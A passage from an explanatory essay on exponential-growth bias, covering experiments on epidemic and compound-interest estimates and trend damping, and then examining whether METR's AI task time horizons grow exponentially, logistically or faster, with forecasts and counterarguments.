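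In the other study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that people tend to imagine steady growth when cases were doubling every three days. Compared with participants who read no warning, they gave estimates that curved upwards more, and they supported social distancing more strongly. The step-by-step group in the 15-day study also supported it more. The evidence for these changes in opinion (p = 0.019 and 0.024) is weaker than the evidence for the changed estimates, and the warning may have worked partly by alarming people. Earlier researchers had mostly found that instructions made little difference. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people listened this time because the subject affected them personally.

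Logarithmic graphs are another possible remedy, since they show exponential growth as a straight line. Hutzler and colleagues (2021) asked people to continue epidemic curves and found their estimates much more accurate on logarithmic scales than on linear ones. The estimates on logarithmic scales were about right when growth was around 31%. But logarithmic graphs are harder to read for other purposes. The editorial *Highlights in psychology* (2023) summarizes an experiment by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023). People made more mistakes describing a logarithmic graph than a linear one, but the linear graph misled them when they made predictions. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems.

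The studies differ so much that it is hard to say how large the bias is on average or which remedy works best. In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) planned a systematic review and had found about a dozen suitable studies by February 2022. They judged the methods and measurements too varied to combine into a single estimate.

### Debt and savings

The bias could cost people money when they deal with compound interest. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied American households' finances using national surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, guess the total they would repay, and then say what interest rate that implied. Households that underestimated the rate by a wider margin tended to borrow more, save less and prefer shorter loans, even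 after Stango and Zinman allowed for income and many other differences.

This is a correlation, and a wrong answer to the question can reflect more than one mistake. Suppose someone guesses a total repayment of $1,200 on the $1,000 loan. The obvious answer for the interest rate is 20%, but the true rate is about 35%. Most of that gap comes from the monthly repayments rather than from compounding. Because the borrower repays part of the loan every month, the average debt is only about $540, and the $200 in interest is 37% of that. A person who understands exponential growth could still get this wrong by forgetting the repayments.

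In a paper on pensions, Timmons and McGowan (2024) describe trouble with compound interest and also a systematic tendency to underestimate simple accumulation. If people guess too low even when they only have to add up contributions, some of what researchers attribute to exponential-growth bias may be a more general tendency to underestimate totals.

### When a low guess is a good forecast

The low guesses may be reasonable, because growth outside the laboratory usually slows and a person who expects less than exponential growth will often be right. Forecasting researchers use the term "trend damping" for the habit of predicting a smaller change than the trend so far implies.

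Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested three explanations in 2013 for damping, the tendency to forecast less change than a trend implies. People might start from the last value and adjust too little, drift towards the average of the other trends in the experiment, or have learned from experience that trends tend to flatten. Too little adjustment would always produce damping, but people overshot when a trend was shallow or already slowing. Both also occurred when each person saw only one series, so other trends in the session can't have caused them. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people's forecasts are adapted to the growth they normally encounter.

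The "correct" answer to the pollution index question requires pollution to rise almost 150-fold in five years, and a sensible person might well doubt that. Schonger and Sele acknowledge in a footnote that a logistic curve may describe the long run better. The epidemic soon slowed. The United States had about 85,000 confirmed cases on 26 March 2020, and Lammers and colleagues had told their participants that the number was doubling every three days. At that rate it would have reached 2.7 million by 10 April. It reached about 500,000, partly because most states had ordered people to stay at home. A guess of a fifth of the exponential figure would have counted as an underestimate but been nearly right.

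Trend damping can't explain all of the underestimation, however. Schonger and Sele's two groups read about the same epidemic growing at the same speed, so any doubts about whether the growth would last should have lowered both medians equally. But one median was seventeen times the other, and that difference must come from how people handle percentages. Doubt about the future also can't explain a low guess about a savings account with a fixed interest rate, because the contract guarantees the growth.

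The experiment can't explain the rest of the gap, between 256,000 and a million. Schonger and Sele asked how many people "will be infected", but not whether participants believed that cases would keep doubling for a month. Some participants may have miscounted, and others may have counted correctly and then lowered their answer because they doubted the doubling would last. Any forecast from real measurements, such as transistor counts, has the same problem, because a guess below the exponential is a mistake only if growth stays exponential.

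## Does AI progress grow like the grains on the board?

AI progress has been roughly exponential since 2019 by the best-known measure, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. The doubling time has shortened from about seven months to under four. But a task's length is the time a person would need to do it, so doubling that length does not mean doubling an AI system's ability. AI systems also do much worse on everyday research work than on test problems.

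### What METR measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists with about five years' experience to attempt more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

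OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks about that long, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works, because agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

| Model | METR's figure published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
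| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The later figures are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks for its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

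Small differences in the doubling time have a large effect on later growth. This table shows how long a horizon of one working week would become after three years.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | One week becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35-fold | 35 weeks |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold | about 10 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024-fold | about 20 years |

The doubling time is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. An error that grows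 with the length of the task would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. If that is the first square, AI has reached roughly square 17, although the number depends on where the count starts, as it does with computing.

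### What a doubled horizon means

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the horizon as a measure of capability. It assumes that the 80% horizon will keep doubling every seven months and concludes that by 2030 AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. It adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

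GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Two hundred times that is 83 hours, so the forecast describes an AI system with an 80% chance of finishing a software task that takes a person about two working weeks. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 had an 80% horizon of one minute. A programmer who can handle a two-week project is much more useful than one who can only handle one-minute jobs, but "5000 times more capable" doesn't sensibly describe the difference. The forecast date may also be too late, because the 80% horizon would reach 83 hours around the end of 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

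Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

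Lewis (2026) makes the objection more general in *General capability*. Saying that capability grows exponentially requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth. No measure of AI capability has this property. The king's officials could count grains, but METR can only count hours of human work, so its exponential trend describes growth in those hours.

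### Exponential or logistic?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, doubt that even the horizon is growing exponentially. They took the 15 models that had led METR's measurements up to November 2025 and fitted a logistic curve to them:

*h* = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the model's release date, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

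This result depends heavily on the measure of fit. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a 150-minute horizon counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% error on a 1.5-minute horizon, and a few recent models largely determine the curve. Their logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error.

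METR prefers an exponential for two reasons. The curve fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR had also seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The two columns that stood at 32 and 31 after five steps had the same problem.

Newer models have exceeded the logistic curve's ceiling. At the curve's inflection point, in June 2025, the longest measured horizon was between 92 minutes (o3) and 110 minutes (Grok 4, released that July). A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the ceiling must be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that in December 2025, two months before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about ten times the ceiling.

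Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the horizon is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and "reasoning" (training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering). Each follows its own logistic curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. This resembles Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, except that growth stops unless someone invents a third technology. Its forecast stays close to METR's original seven-month trend until July 2026 and then flattens. But that trend implies a horizon of only about six hours in July 2026, so the newest models have exceeded this forecast too.

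The change in the growth rate also counts against their argument. They prove that when several equal logistic curves multiply together, growth slows each time one of them passes its inflection point, but METR's doubling times have become shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Part of the change comes from METR's choice of tasks, since a revision in January 2026 alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

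Ge and colleagues are right that the data alone can't rule out a higher ceiling. But at tenfold growth a year, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only about a year.

### Test problems and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects instead that the horizon greatly overstates what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the METR horizons of recent models from their scores on other benchmarks and compared them with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes.

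Naam's figures for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November on how its researchers use coding agents.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long OpenAI estimated a person would take. The last two rows below are rough estimates, made by drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates.

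| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. It hardly grew in seven months, which supports Naam's further claim that internal horizons grow much more slowly than in the forecasts. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original trend. How fast progress at OpenAI looks therefore depends on the chosen success rate.

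Naam answers three objections in an addendum: that the benchmark index is a poor basis for estimating horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. The third objection could matter a great deal for horizons measured at 80% success. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible as set, no agent could reach 80% at any length. The objection about Anthropic is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

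METR warned against reading the time horizon as a measure of ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people it times are new to the problem, so an employee who knows the project would often finish sooner.

AI also does worse where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Hong tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In an analysis of several progress measures, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can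 train models on the result.

### From capability to economic effect

Even a reliable AI system changes the economy only when people use it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of their effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. The slow productivity growth after 2006 fits this view.

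AI prices, by contrast, are falling. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or halves every 3.2 months. Answering one question on a PhD-level science test, at 75% accuracy, cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. At that price, a firm can try AI on work that would not have justified the expense a year earlier.

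Both claims can be true, because even when the price falls, people still have to redesign jobs and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The fall also applies to a fixed level of performance, and people who want the best results keep buying more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. OpenAI expects a delay even in its own laboratories. Its earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with those figures.

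### Growth faster than exponential

If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that anything like this will happen soon. He estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because progress gets harder and needs ever more resources.

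The companies' evidence is mixed. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, while Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. A single doubling of the pace would halve the doubling time once, and growth would then be exponential again. Growth stays faster than exponential only if the speed-up keeps increasing. METR's shortening doubling times fit that pattern, but they also fit a temporary boost from the training behind reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, took the second view and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not come by November 2026.

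### The appeal to bias

O'Neill and colleagues support their forecast by pointing out that people tend to expect linear change, and suggest that people may be making this mistake about AI. But the experiments on exponential-growth bias can't show that AI progress is exponential, or how long it will stay that way.

Many forecasts of AI progress have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 and reviewed the results in 2025. AI experts gave an 8.6% probability that AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But a gold medal is a fixed threshold, and the forecasters may have misjudged how close AI already was to it, so their error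 doesn't show that they misjudged an exponential curve.

Cotra's forecast was too low for a different reason. She calculated exponential growth correctly from a starting horizon of five hours, but used too long a doubling time. In January 2026 she expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By November the horizon was about a working week.

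Other forecasts were too high. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% horizon. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and no model released that year came close. These forecasters understood exponential growth and allowed for acceleration, but they expected the acceleration sooner than it came.
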